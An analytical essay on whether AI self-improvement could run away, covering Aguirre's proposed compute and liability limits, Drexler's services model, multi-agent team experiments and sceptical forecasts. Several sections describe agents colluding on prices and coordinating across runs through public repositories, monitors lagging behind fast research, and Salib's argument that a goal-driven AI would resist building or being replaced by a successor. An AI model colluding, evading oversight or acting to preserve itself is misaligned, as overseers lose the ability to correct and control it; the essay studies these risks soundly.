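Both men had a point. AI companies still buy their chips from elsewhere and learn from published research, as Hanson would expect. But if software improvements alone can drive runaway self-improvement, a company could cause it without making everything it uses. Whether this could happen therefore depends largely on how much of its software progress a leading company creates by itself, which outsiders can't easily measure.

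### One model, one group of agents or one company

UberTool is a company, while Aguirre is mostly concerned with AI systems. The risks differ depending on whether capabilities are combined in a single model, a group of cooperating agents, or a company that owns many separate tools.

When one model has all the abilities, they are stored in the same set of numbers, so its developers can't simply delete one ability. Anyone who steals the model gets the whole combination. Every copy also has the same faults, so if one of a hundred thousand copies tended to deceive people, the rest probably would too.

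A group of agents can have the same abilities spread across several models, with ordinary software passing work between them. Tests of each model might miss what the group can do, but operators can separate the models by cutting a connection or requiring a person to approve a handover. Aguirre favours systems of this general kind, in which people can follow how the parts work together and no single part comes close to AGI. He cites similar proposals, including K. Eric Drexler's for separate AI services. Whether groups of agents are easier to control in practice needs separate evidence.

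A company can combine capabilities without giving any AI much independence. Its staff might pass work between separate tools for coding, designing experiments and analysing the results. The company could get far ahead of its competitors this way. The main danger would then be that a few people had too much power, since the tools couldn't pursue plans on their own.

The five-stage example applies to all of these arrangements. A company with five narrow tools and automatic handovers would get the full hundredfold speed-up without a general model. Keeping models narrow therefore wouldn't by itself prevent very fast self-improvement. It would mainly make it harder for the systems to act outside the laboratory.

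### Aguirre's proposed limits

Aguirre would start with liability law, because governments could change it faster than they could set up a new regulator. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability, which means they would pay for any harm the system did even if nobody could prove they had been careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive, used relatively little compute, or came with strong guarantees of safety and control.

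Regulation with five tiers of risk would follow. In the table, a "safety case" is a documented argument that the risk of serious harm is acceptably low.

| Tier | Type of system | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | Possibly a safety case before release |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration before training; a safety case and independent audits before release |
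| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval before training; guaranteed limits on risk and a permanent off switch before release |
| 4 | Above either of two limits on compute | A ban until countries agree to lift the limit |

The biggest difficulty is that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to increase the others, as Aguirre says in a footnote. He adds that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody could easily make autonomous. A calculation in *Keep the Future Human* helps explain why. If a task has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 97% of the time, it completes the whole task only about half the time. At 90% per step it would succeed about one time in eight, and at 99.9% about 98% of the time. A developer who only wanted to reduce errors could therefore turn an adviser that needs constant checking into an agent that can work alone.

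Aguirre's definition partly addresses this by counting a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. But by that standard, almost any expert general model might belong in tier 3 once the software for turning models into agents works well. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what to do. He doesn't present either approach as proven, and a company would have to give up useful abilities to adopt them.

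The compute limits are a backstop that doesn't require anyone to judge how autonomous or intelligent a system is. Aguirre proposes starting with a maximum of 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations for training, more than any model had used when he wrote, and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running a system. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 model, from around the end of 2024, needed roughly that speed to keep pace with a person on difficult puzzles. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could require these chips to report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless someone renews their permission.

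These limits would apply to groups of agents as well as to single models. The total for any output would include the compute behind every model that contributed to it and the compute used to prepare its data. Splitting a large system into smaller ones wouldn't get around the limits if the parts used one another's results. The count would restart only where a human had significantly changed the input to the next step, so the rule would favour the kind of human handover that slows the five-stage project down.

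Better software would gradually weaken the limits. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at that rate, after five years a developer could do with 10<sup>27</sup> operations what would have taken about 10<sup>29</sup> at the start. A self-improvement loop would speed this up, so the limits would weaken fastest in the situation they are meant to prevent. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limits to compensate, but the agency would first have to find out about each gain in efficiency, and the companies that made the gains would have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

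## The view that the loop runs through many separate systems

Aguirre's proposals mainly address an AI that is autonomous, general and highly intelligent all at once. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that fast self-improvement doesn't need such a system. He thought the most direct route to an intelligence explosion was to automate AI research, and that many separate tools, each with a limited task, could do this.

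### Research as a set of services

Drexler preferred to ask how people produce AI systems and what they use them for. People produce them through research and development, and use them for services such as translating a document or checking a design. He objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a mind with goals.

Research and development is a collection of tasks. One service might generate training data, another might propose changes to a model's design, and another might run the tests. Once AI does enough of these tasks, each improved service helps improve the others. For example, the data service gets better when the design service finds a better design for it, without ever changing its own code. Hanson's imaginary company UberTool had a similar circle of tools but kept its improvements to itself, whereas Drexler expected improvement to happen across distributed systems.

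He called the end point "comprehensive AI services". One service would develop new services, so the collection could learn to meet almost any request even if no single part could. Its products would include agents that act independently, but they wouldn't drive the progress.

Drexler also argued that any technique that let an agent improve itself would speed up ordinary AI research first. By the time a powerful self-modifying agent was easy to build, the world would already have services at a superintelligent level, so the agent would add little. This is reassuring only if many people have those services. If one company kept them to itself, everyone else could face the agent without them.

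### Oversight without a speed limit

A service can be extremely good at its task without doing anything else. In Drexler's example, a superhuman translator would need broad knowledge of the world but would only translate. He also separates learning from doing the work. A copy that translates contracts doesn't have to learn from them. The developer can collect experience from many copies, decide what the next version should learn and test that version before releasing it, so people regularly get a chance to reject a new version.

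None of this limits how fast the research goes. Drexler argues that people can guide and monitor research from outside the loop, without taking part in it, so their oversight need not slow basic research. That would avoid most of the delay of having a person approve every handover between tools.

But people who only monitor a process find out afterwards what it did. Suppose the services produce a new generation of research tools every day, and a team of reviewers needs a week to understand each generation. Even with enough teams to review every generation, people would always be about seven generations behind. They could still switch the services off or refuse to release a product, but they would be making those decisions with information about a week out of date.

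Separate services could therefore make AI less likely to displace humanity but do nothing to prevent an intelligence explosion. They might even make one easier to start, because nobody would have to invent a general agent first.

Drexler doesn't claim the services would be safe. They could help someone build a dangerous agent, give criminals new abilities, or produce seductive and addictive products. But he thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, whereas Aguirre expects executives to do so step by step. The difference might be small in practice, because an executive who approves AI plans without understanding them still formally makes the decisions.

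### One general model in many roles

The main objection to Drexler's view is that AI developed differently. OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after his report, and general language models have dominated the field since. A single model can translate, write code, answer medical questions and help with AI research.

Drexler conceded much of this in 2023. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but wrote that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex to be practical. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them.

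He replied that a general model can still do a narrow job. Developers adapt it with further training and instructions, then combine it with other models and ordinary software. Many AI products now work this way. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing on AI and liability law, describes products in which a main agent splits up a user's request and passes the pieces to specialised agents, often built by other companies. She argues that legal rules for AI agents are now being written as if each product had only one agent. This is a problem for Aguirre's plan, which starts with liability, because a system that causes harm could contain parts from several companies.

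The reply is right about products, but it weakens what "separate" means. A system trained only to translate can't design an experiment, but a general model working as a translator may have that ability. It stays in its role because of its instructions and training, and because its operator hasn't given it tools for anything else. Those restrictions can fail in ways that a missing ability can't, for instance if someone sets the permissions wrongly or persuades the model to ignore its instructions.

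Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents running on the same model started building a game together, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. The matching names were harmless, but a mistake repeated across many copies might cause harm.

In another of Anthropic's tests, three to eight agents sold goods that they had all bought at the same cost, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they could send private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

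Drexler argued that people could easily prevent collusion between AI systems. His conditions included giving the systems different abilities, knowledge and roles, making them compete to find one another's mistakes, and keeping them from remembering earlier dealings. The agents in the price experiment shared a model and dealt with each other repeatedly, so the result doesn't refute him. But it suggests that running several agents isn't enough to prevent collusion, and that someone has to create his conditions deliberately. Even agents that are supposed to be separate may find a way to coordinate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* includes a case in which agents in different test runs did so through public code repositories.

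### Would an AI want to build its successor?

Drexler's loop works only if AI systems do the research that people give them. Salib, a law professor, argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI with its own goals would often have good reason to refuse. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" loosely, to describe how a system that pursues goals would behave.

The usual argument is that an AI would improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib replies that a more capable successor threatens the AI in the same way that a more capable AI threatens people. If the successor has different goals, it may take the AI's resources or shut it down.

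Giving the successor the same training wouldn't solve this, because AI systems can learn goals that differ from the ones their training rewards. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, always with more chests than keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although the extra keys were useless. It had learned to value collecting keys for its own sake.

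Salib applies this to an AI that earns rewards for making paper clips by bending metal and comes to value the bending itself. It uses the same rewards to train a better successor, which discovers that casting the clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, as the designers wanted, but the first AI now has a powerful rival for the world's metal. Exact copies could be rivals too, if each cares only about the metal it bends itself.

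Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and ensuring that a successor shares its goals (its own alignment problem). It has a reason to pause if it recognises the danger before it can solve the alignment problem, but not if it can solve the problem first. Salib expects recognising the danger to be the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI is roughly as capable as humans, at least if the decision is up to the AIs.

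This argument hardly applies to systems that just carry out research tasks. Claude already does some of the work on its successors at Anthropic. An agent that fixes a bug in the training code has no reason to refuse unless it has goals that outlast the task, realises what the code is for and expects to lose out. Dividing research into small services, as Drexler proposes, makes these conditions less likely and would therefore remove the reluctance that Salib is counting on.

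Salib acknowledges that the argument also does not protect people from an AI that has solved its own alignment problem. Such an AI could build successors that reliably shared its goals. People would most need a pause if those goals conflicted with human interests, but Salib's reason for one would no longer apply.

An AI with lasting goals might help build its successor even if it couldn't ensure that the successor would share those goals. Its developer will probably replace it within months, so refusing wouldn't save it, and helping might at least let it influence what its successor values. People don't always stop when they recognise a danger either. Salib mentions that the heads of all three major AI companies signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies kept building more capable models. He suggests that AIs might cooperate better than humans to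 avoid such a race, but they would also have to overcome the people who decide what to train. His argument is a reason to doubt that every capable AI would try to improve itself, but not a good reason to expect the loop to stop.

### What large teams of agents have achieved

The best-known demonstration of agents working together is a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995 in a 129-page paper. Formalising such a proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude did this in 11 days, with about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who had been working on a rival formalisation, congratulated Anthropic on a complete proof.

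Dozens of agents worked in parallel to write the statements, check one another's statements and prove them. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, these checks caught several false statements before any agent tried to prove them. Humans sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of one another's work. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on the others.

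*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a second attempt at Anthropic, with 1,000 agents and without that platform or a human directing the work. One agent led, and the other 999 helped. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first attempt, using a third as many tokens and writing a proof one-seventh as long.

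The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra agents, because the second team also ran on a newer model, and Anthropic gave it 60 statements to aim for and 47 results that the first team had already proved. But the experiment does show that a thousand copies of a model can cooperate on a long project using fairly ordinary tools. That matters for the software-only argument, which depends on large numbers of copies doing useful research in parallel.

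Mathematics in Lean is unusually well suited to this because the work divides into thousands of pieces and a computer can reject a false proof at once. AI research has no such check, since a new training method may look good in small tests and fail in a large model, and finding out takes compute and time.

Teams have done worse where the work is harder to divide or judge. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and every version was bad. Agents on two older models kept proposing conflicting changes, most of which never made it into the game. Agents on some newer models avoided conflicts mostly by not editing one another's files. Only agents on Sonnet 5, the most recent model tested, shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

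These teams also differ from the system Drexler described in 2019. All 1,000 agents in the Fermat project ran on the same general model, so they had the same abilities even though they worked on separate tasks.

### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to test whether agents that are safe by themselves are at least as safe when they work as a team. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

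The test group had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to either fall short of 95% or spend too much.

In some runs, one agent built the whole program. In others, a manager divided the work among eight coders running the same model as the manager. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

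More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, the gap for Mythos Preview was 3 points, the smallest of the five. So a developer can't predict how safely a team will act from how its model behaves alone or how a team behaves on another task.

Much of the sepsis gap came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer of the missed cases. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Across all the models, single agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams' programs. The difference shrank to about 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for whether the agents had tested the program,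 noticed harm and tried to fix it. The evidence for this explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

This is awkward for the services model, because Drexler wants each component to stick to its task, and the coders did. Staying within an assigned task is usually good behaviour, but here it often meant that no agent took responsibility for whether the whole program would harm patients.

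Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe, and make one coder responsible for safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this made teams about as safe as single agents with every model. It worked by giving one agent a view of the whole system and authority over all of it, which are among the things lost when work is split between agents.

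Important information can also get lost between agents. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts among them so that the facts known to all four favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. In an AI company, one service might know that a new model had behaved strangely in a test, and another might know that the test was the only safeguard before release.

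The sepsis study covered only Claude models and gave them goals that could not all be met. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) reports a related problem with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four of its simulated settings, including a group food order, people got worse results overall when each had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Those agents represented different users, so the result is weaker evidence about a team of agents inside one AI company, but it makes it less likely that the problem is limited to Claude.

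### What separation would buy

The benefits depend on what a developer separates.

| What the developer separates | What this makes harder | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities, by using models that each lack the others' skills | One stolen or faulty model acting capably in many fields | The models together could still do research very fast |
| Roles, by giving copies of one general model different tools and permissions | An agent doing things its job doesn't require | The copies share faults, and one might get round its restrictions |
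| Ownership, by buying services from several companies | One company controlling the whole loop | No company may take responsibility for the whole |

Separating abilities would give the most protection against an AI that acts against people's wishes, because an agent can't misuse a skill it doesn't have. But developers have the least commercial reason to choose this option, since one general model can do many jobs. Separating roles costs less and helps with oversight. In the second Fermat project, the agents exchanged their work through a shared database and code repository, which people or monitoring software could read. One agent working alone would have had less need to write its plans down where others could see them.

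To get these benefits, a developer would have to put a person or an AI in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to stop it. With a person in charge, the system could safely go only as fast as that person could follow. An AI could keep up more easily, but it would need broad knowledge and authority over the other agents, which would make it closer to the kind of system that separation is meant to avoid.

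Separate services could still drive a sudden takeoff. A government that wanted to slow it would therefore have to limit something all the services need, such as compute, or require people to approve each new generation before the services could use it to build the next.

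## The case that a sudden takeoff is very unlikely soon

How urgent it is to slow the self-improvement loop depends on how fast it would otherwise run. Many people accept that AI already helps to improve itself and expect it to change the world enormously, but still think a sudden takeoff in the next few years is very unlikely. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. Someone can therefore agree about the direction but doubt the speed.

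### Never, not suddenly and not soon

Some sceptics think an intelligence explosion will never happen. According to *Morning Coffee*, François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize for AI research, argued in 2017 that it was essentially impossible. In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang asks what self-improvement would look like in people. Someone with a very high IQ would have to find a way to give another person an even higher one, and that person would have to do the same for someone else. Chiang sees no reason to think intelligence works like that. But AI companies can copy a model or train a new one from scratch in three months, and nobody can do either with a brilliant person. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues more mildly that an explosion is possible but not inevitable, because the effort each gain requires also rises.

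Others think AI might go far beyond human ability, but slowly enough for people to respond along the way. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold this view. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they don't necessarily rule out superintelligent models, but they do reject a fast takeoff that produces them within a few years.

A sudden takeoff could still happen later even if it doesn't happen soon. The technologist Ramez Naam mostly argues that it won't happen soon, as does the AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom Lambert (2026) quotes with approval in *Where I stand on RSI*. Ngo expects no superintelligence within eight years, but thinks things will move so fast that the people who predicted it will seem to have been right.

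A more general argument against a takeoff soon is that nobody has any basis for a date. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that the claim that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030 is baseless, because nobody can say exactly which operations a machine would have to carry out to build a smarter one. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that, by the same reasoning, no one could ever have expected an invention before knowing how to build it. The reply seems right, but it shows only that a forecast is possible, without showing that 2030 is a good one.

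If a sudden takeoff is some way off, governments have time to prepare but must still be ready when it starts, whereas a gradual one would let them learn as they go. The economist Noah Smith is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) suspects that the safety debate has been organised around the wrong event.

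### Naam on the rising cost of progress

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, concedes that AI is already helping to improve itself, is already superhuman in some narrow areas, and will keep improving faster than nearly any other technology. Naam asks whether even a fully autonomous self-improvement loop would run away.

Real research is harder than benchmarks, which is one reason to doubt that a sudden takeoff will come soon. Research projects often start without the well-defined task and score that a benchmark provides, and part of the work is finding out what to measure. Naam thinks measured progress in the real world looks nothing like *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman by 2027, or like forecasts based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests.

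Another is that impressive figures about AI's contribution lead to much smaller gains in overall progress, as Amdahl's law would predict.

The most important step in the argument is that improving AI at a steady pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. In an example with invented numbers, each year's improvement takes three times as much research effort as the last, and a company doubles its staff and chips every year. AI then has to make the staff and chips 1.5 times as productive as the year before to keep progress steady. After five years they are more than seven times as productive, but the models are still improving at the original rate. An employee would truthfully report that AI had transformed the work, even though an outsider would see no acceleration in the results.

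This explains how AI could do so much of the work without causing runaway self-improvement. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that everyone needs better data.

The best reply is that this estimate describes the loop as it is now. Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that the feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but they find that it seems to be getting stronger. To conclude that a sudden takeoff won't happen soon, Naam must also show that the loop will strengthen slowly, which is harder to establish.

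Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but in November METR published an estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. Salvaggio, who is himself sceptical of self-improvement, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell its shares to the public. If METR is right, the doubling would be a sign of acceleration, though one doubling is compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself.

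### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the models to become central to their own development without a fast takeoff. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay he published in March 2026, lists three assumptions behind a runaway:

1. The loop is closed, so models can keep improving themselves and producing further models.
2. The loop amplifies itself, so each model brings a bigger improvement than the last.
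3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

Lambert thinks friction undermines all of them, and that progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential in hindsight.

The strongest objection to the second assumption is that AI can automate too narrow a range of research. Agents can already run experiments by themselves to reduce a model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. But a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together and track many measures at once. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at anything else. So an AI could get much better at improving one measure without getting much better at building its successor. Lambert remembers similar excitement about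 AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of models, during his doctorate, and says it never changed his job.

Diminishing returns to adding agents weaken the third assumption. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar ideas, so adding more of them leads to more repetition.

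People decide who gets the chips, which keeps the loop from closing. Lambert estimates that the optimisation work AI does now costs under a million dollars a day, and he doubts that any company would let AI run research worth billions from start to finish. He calls this a small source of friction, but one that better models will never remove.

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is the most direct reply to the point about narrowness. It argues that AI research has many measurable goals that track general ability, such as test loss, the number of open mathematical problems a model can solve, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements found in one area also often spread to others. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. Developers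 first refined reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on school mathematics and simple programming.

Patel also answers the worry, discussed in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that the loop will run short of good data. In a study he commissioned, better data explained more of the progress in early-stage training between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate it artificially. This is ordinary machine-learning research, so an AI that could do such research could also improve the data.

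The transformer is a favorable example, though, because people remember the ideas that spread and forget the ones that only won on a single test. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat. Patel's list shows that some good measures exist, but it's unclear whether they are good enough for AI to find the last few percent that Lambert worries about.

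The other frictions look weaker than they did in March. A thousand agents have since finished a long mathematical project together, though a computer could check their work at every step. Companies may also be more willing to spend money on automated research than Lambert assumes. According to a report that Smith quotes in his introduction to Naam's essay, Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September that getting AI to do AI research was by far the company's top priority, ahead of making models that sell. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark concludes that everything needed to automate the engineering side of AI development now exists. He thinks that if current trends continue, models may also become creative enough to replace human researchers.

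By September, Lambert expected the cycle of designing and testing experiments to get ten times faster in the near future, but not the work of forming hypotheses and intuitions. This is a large concession, because if people spend a quarter of a project's time on hypotheses and intuition, and everything else gets ten times faster, the whole project gets about three times faster. That would be much faster than today, though not a runaway. Lambert says a breakthrough requiring real imagination would make him expect something less predictable.

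### Speed limits in the laboratory and outside it

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. In a follow-up guide on the website of the same name, they say the core of their thesis is an account of how AI comes to affect society, and that this account doesn't depend on any particular prediction.

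On this account, a new method has to become a useful product, and people then have to adopt it and reorganise their work around it. To illustrate the delay, Narayanan notes in slides for the World Bank that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Slow adoption also holds back the technology itself. He argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did. A car can't encounter every rare situation until it is on many roads, and nobody will allow that until it is fairly safe.

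This is a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals and law firms, but a weaker reason to expect a slow self-improvement loop. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies the key assumption, that nobody can develop human-level AI in the laboratory alone. An AI company can use an automated researcher the day it works, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. The company also produces its own experience of AI research. If that experience is enough to make the next model better at research, slow adoption elsewhere won't slow the loop much.

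*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection, that a transformation can be slow and still be unprecedented. That may be true, but it doesn't support the case for a sudden takeoff.

In September 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its work AI was doing, Narayanan addressed recursive self-improvement directly. He warned against confusing delegated tasks with automated tasks, automated tasks with an automated process, or any of these with faster progress, let alone explosive progress. His main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have now reached that point. They release software somewhat faster but still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

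He expects something similar even if AI can do every task anyone can specify. People would do the essential but hard-to-define work between the tasks. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

But AI might also learn the work between the tasks, and automating the last slow part of a process can produce the kind of jump that Narayanan doubts. He seems to accept part of this. He calls the human bottleneck a good thing, says a fully closed loop could upset the balance of control, and suggests governments regulate such loops directly. So his confidence that a takeoff won't happen depends partly on companies choosing to keep people involved. Even if they don't, he thinks bottlenecks outside AI research would impede superintelligence.

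Experiments might impose a limit that no amount of intelligence can remove. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this mathematically. Suppose a fraction *r* of the ideas a researcher could test would lead somewhere. A researcher with skill *β* picks the best idea with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random, so the chance that a test succeeds is

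*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

If one idea in ten is good, a researcher with a skill of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time and one with a skill of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time, nearly five times as often. The advantage grows as good ideas get rarer, but it can't exceed nine times, the ratio of the two skills. Greater skill also doesn't make each test faster. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when the tests were physical, compared with 9.4 when they were digital.

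The ninefold limit depends on setting the weaker researcher's skill at 0.1. If that skill were 0.009, the limit would be a hundredfold. The model also assumes that a cleverer researcher can't invent quicker tests. And Luuk concedes that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work, which includes most AI research. The argument is therefore stronger against AI inventing new physical technologies overnight than against AI quickly improving its own software.

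Large training runs take longer than any other digital experiments. Ord shows that singular growth, the extreme case, would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero, a stricter condition than earlier models had suggested. An explosion could fall well short of singular growth and still be too fast for governments to keep up with.

### Thorstad's missing argument

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is willing to assume that AI will get close to human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that it will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even growth that would be exceptionally fast in any other field would be too slow for this. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. In a model by the philosopher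 Nick Bostrom, it takes less than 18 months.

Extending a recent trend is not enough to justify a forecast of such growth either. A well-known 1960 model fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He thinks AI systems doing research would have the same trouble, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. Across chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains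 in performance.

Thorstad then considers the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that Turing was only somewhat better at design, yet helped to create the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer. Bostrom gives more detailed arguments, such as that an AI could improve by learning from a much bigger library. Thorstad finds this plausible, but argues that one such gain is no reason to expect gains to continue.

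Thorstad thinks people should give an intelligence explosion a low probability until somebody produces a strong argument for the growth rate, though he doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible. His position is hard to fault as a criticism of the older literature.

The best reply is that Eth and Davidson have now tried, in a model for Forethought that already allows for ideas getting harder to find. One of Thorstad's own examples shows why a growing workforce might outpace that rising difficulty. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose eighteenfold. Because that rise was spread over about 21 doublings, each took only about 15% more research than the one before, far below the 100% at which progress in Eth and Davidson's toy model stops speeding up.

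But this helps the case for a runaway only if every doubling of the technology also doubles the research workforce. Chips clearly didn't do that. Thorstad notes that the best circuits had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. AI software may be different, because more efficient models mean more copies, however one measures intelligence. The disagreement is then about whether twice as many copies get nearly twice as much research done, which neither Thorstad's evidence nor Eth and Davidson's model settles.

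### What 2026 changed

Several sceptics also made claims in 2025 about what AI couldn't do. Some of these have aged badly.

Lambert's *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, April 2025) described AI as getting better at many tasks rather than becoming superhuman in narrow ones. *A Bear Case* predicted that larger models would bring "nothing paradigm-shifting" and that training by trial and error would not generalise much beyond areas where answers are easy to check. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) stated that attempts at self-improvement always levelled off after a cycle or two, and that humans controlled every stage of AI development.

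| Claim in 2025 | Position in late 2026 | What is left of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| AI isn't becoming superhuman in narrow tasks (Interconnects) | Overtaken. Patel notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics | Each further task may cost more to master |
| Larger models will bring nothing fundamentally new (*A Bear Case*) | Overtaken by the same results | Progress may still be slower where answers are hard to check |
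| Humans control every stage of AI development (El Louadi) | Mostly overtaken. AI does some of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision | No AI yet builds its successor by itself |

The point about answers that are hard to check has held up best. Patel says the same GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But this limits a takeoff only if AI research is hard to check, and Patel disputes that it is.

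El Louadi also argued that AI progress is getting more expensive. Between 2020 and 2025, yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU is a poor measure for this comparison because scores can't go above 100 and the best models were getting close. But the underlying idea is sound, and much the same as Naam's. A model that solves a famous problem doesn't refute it, because the idea is about how much more effort the next improvement will take.

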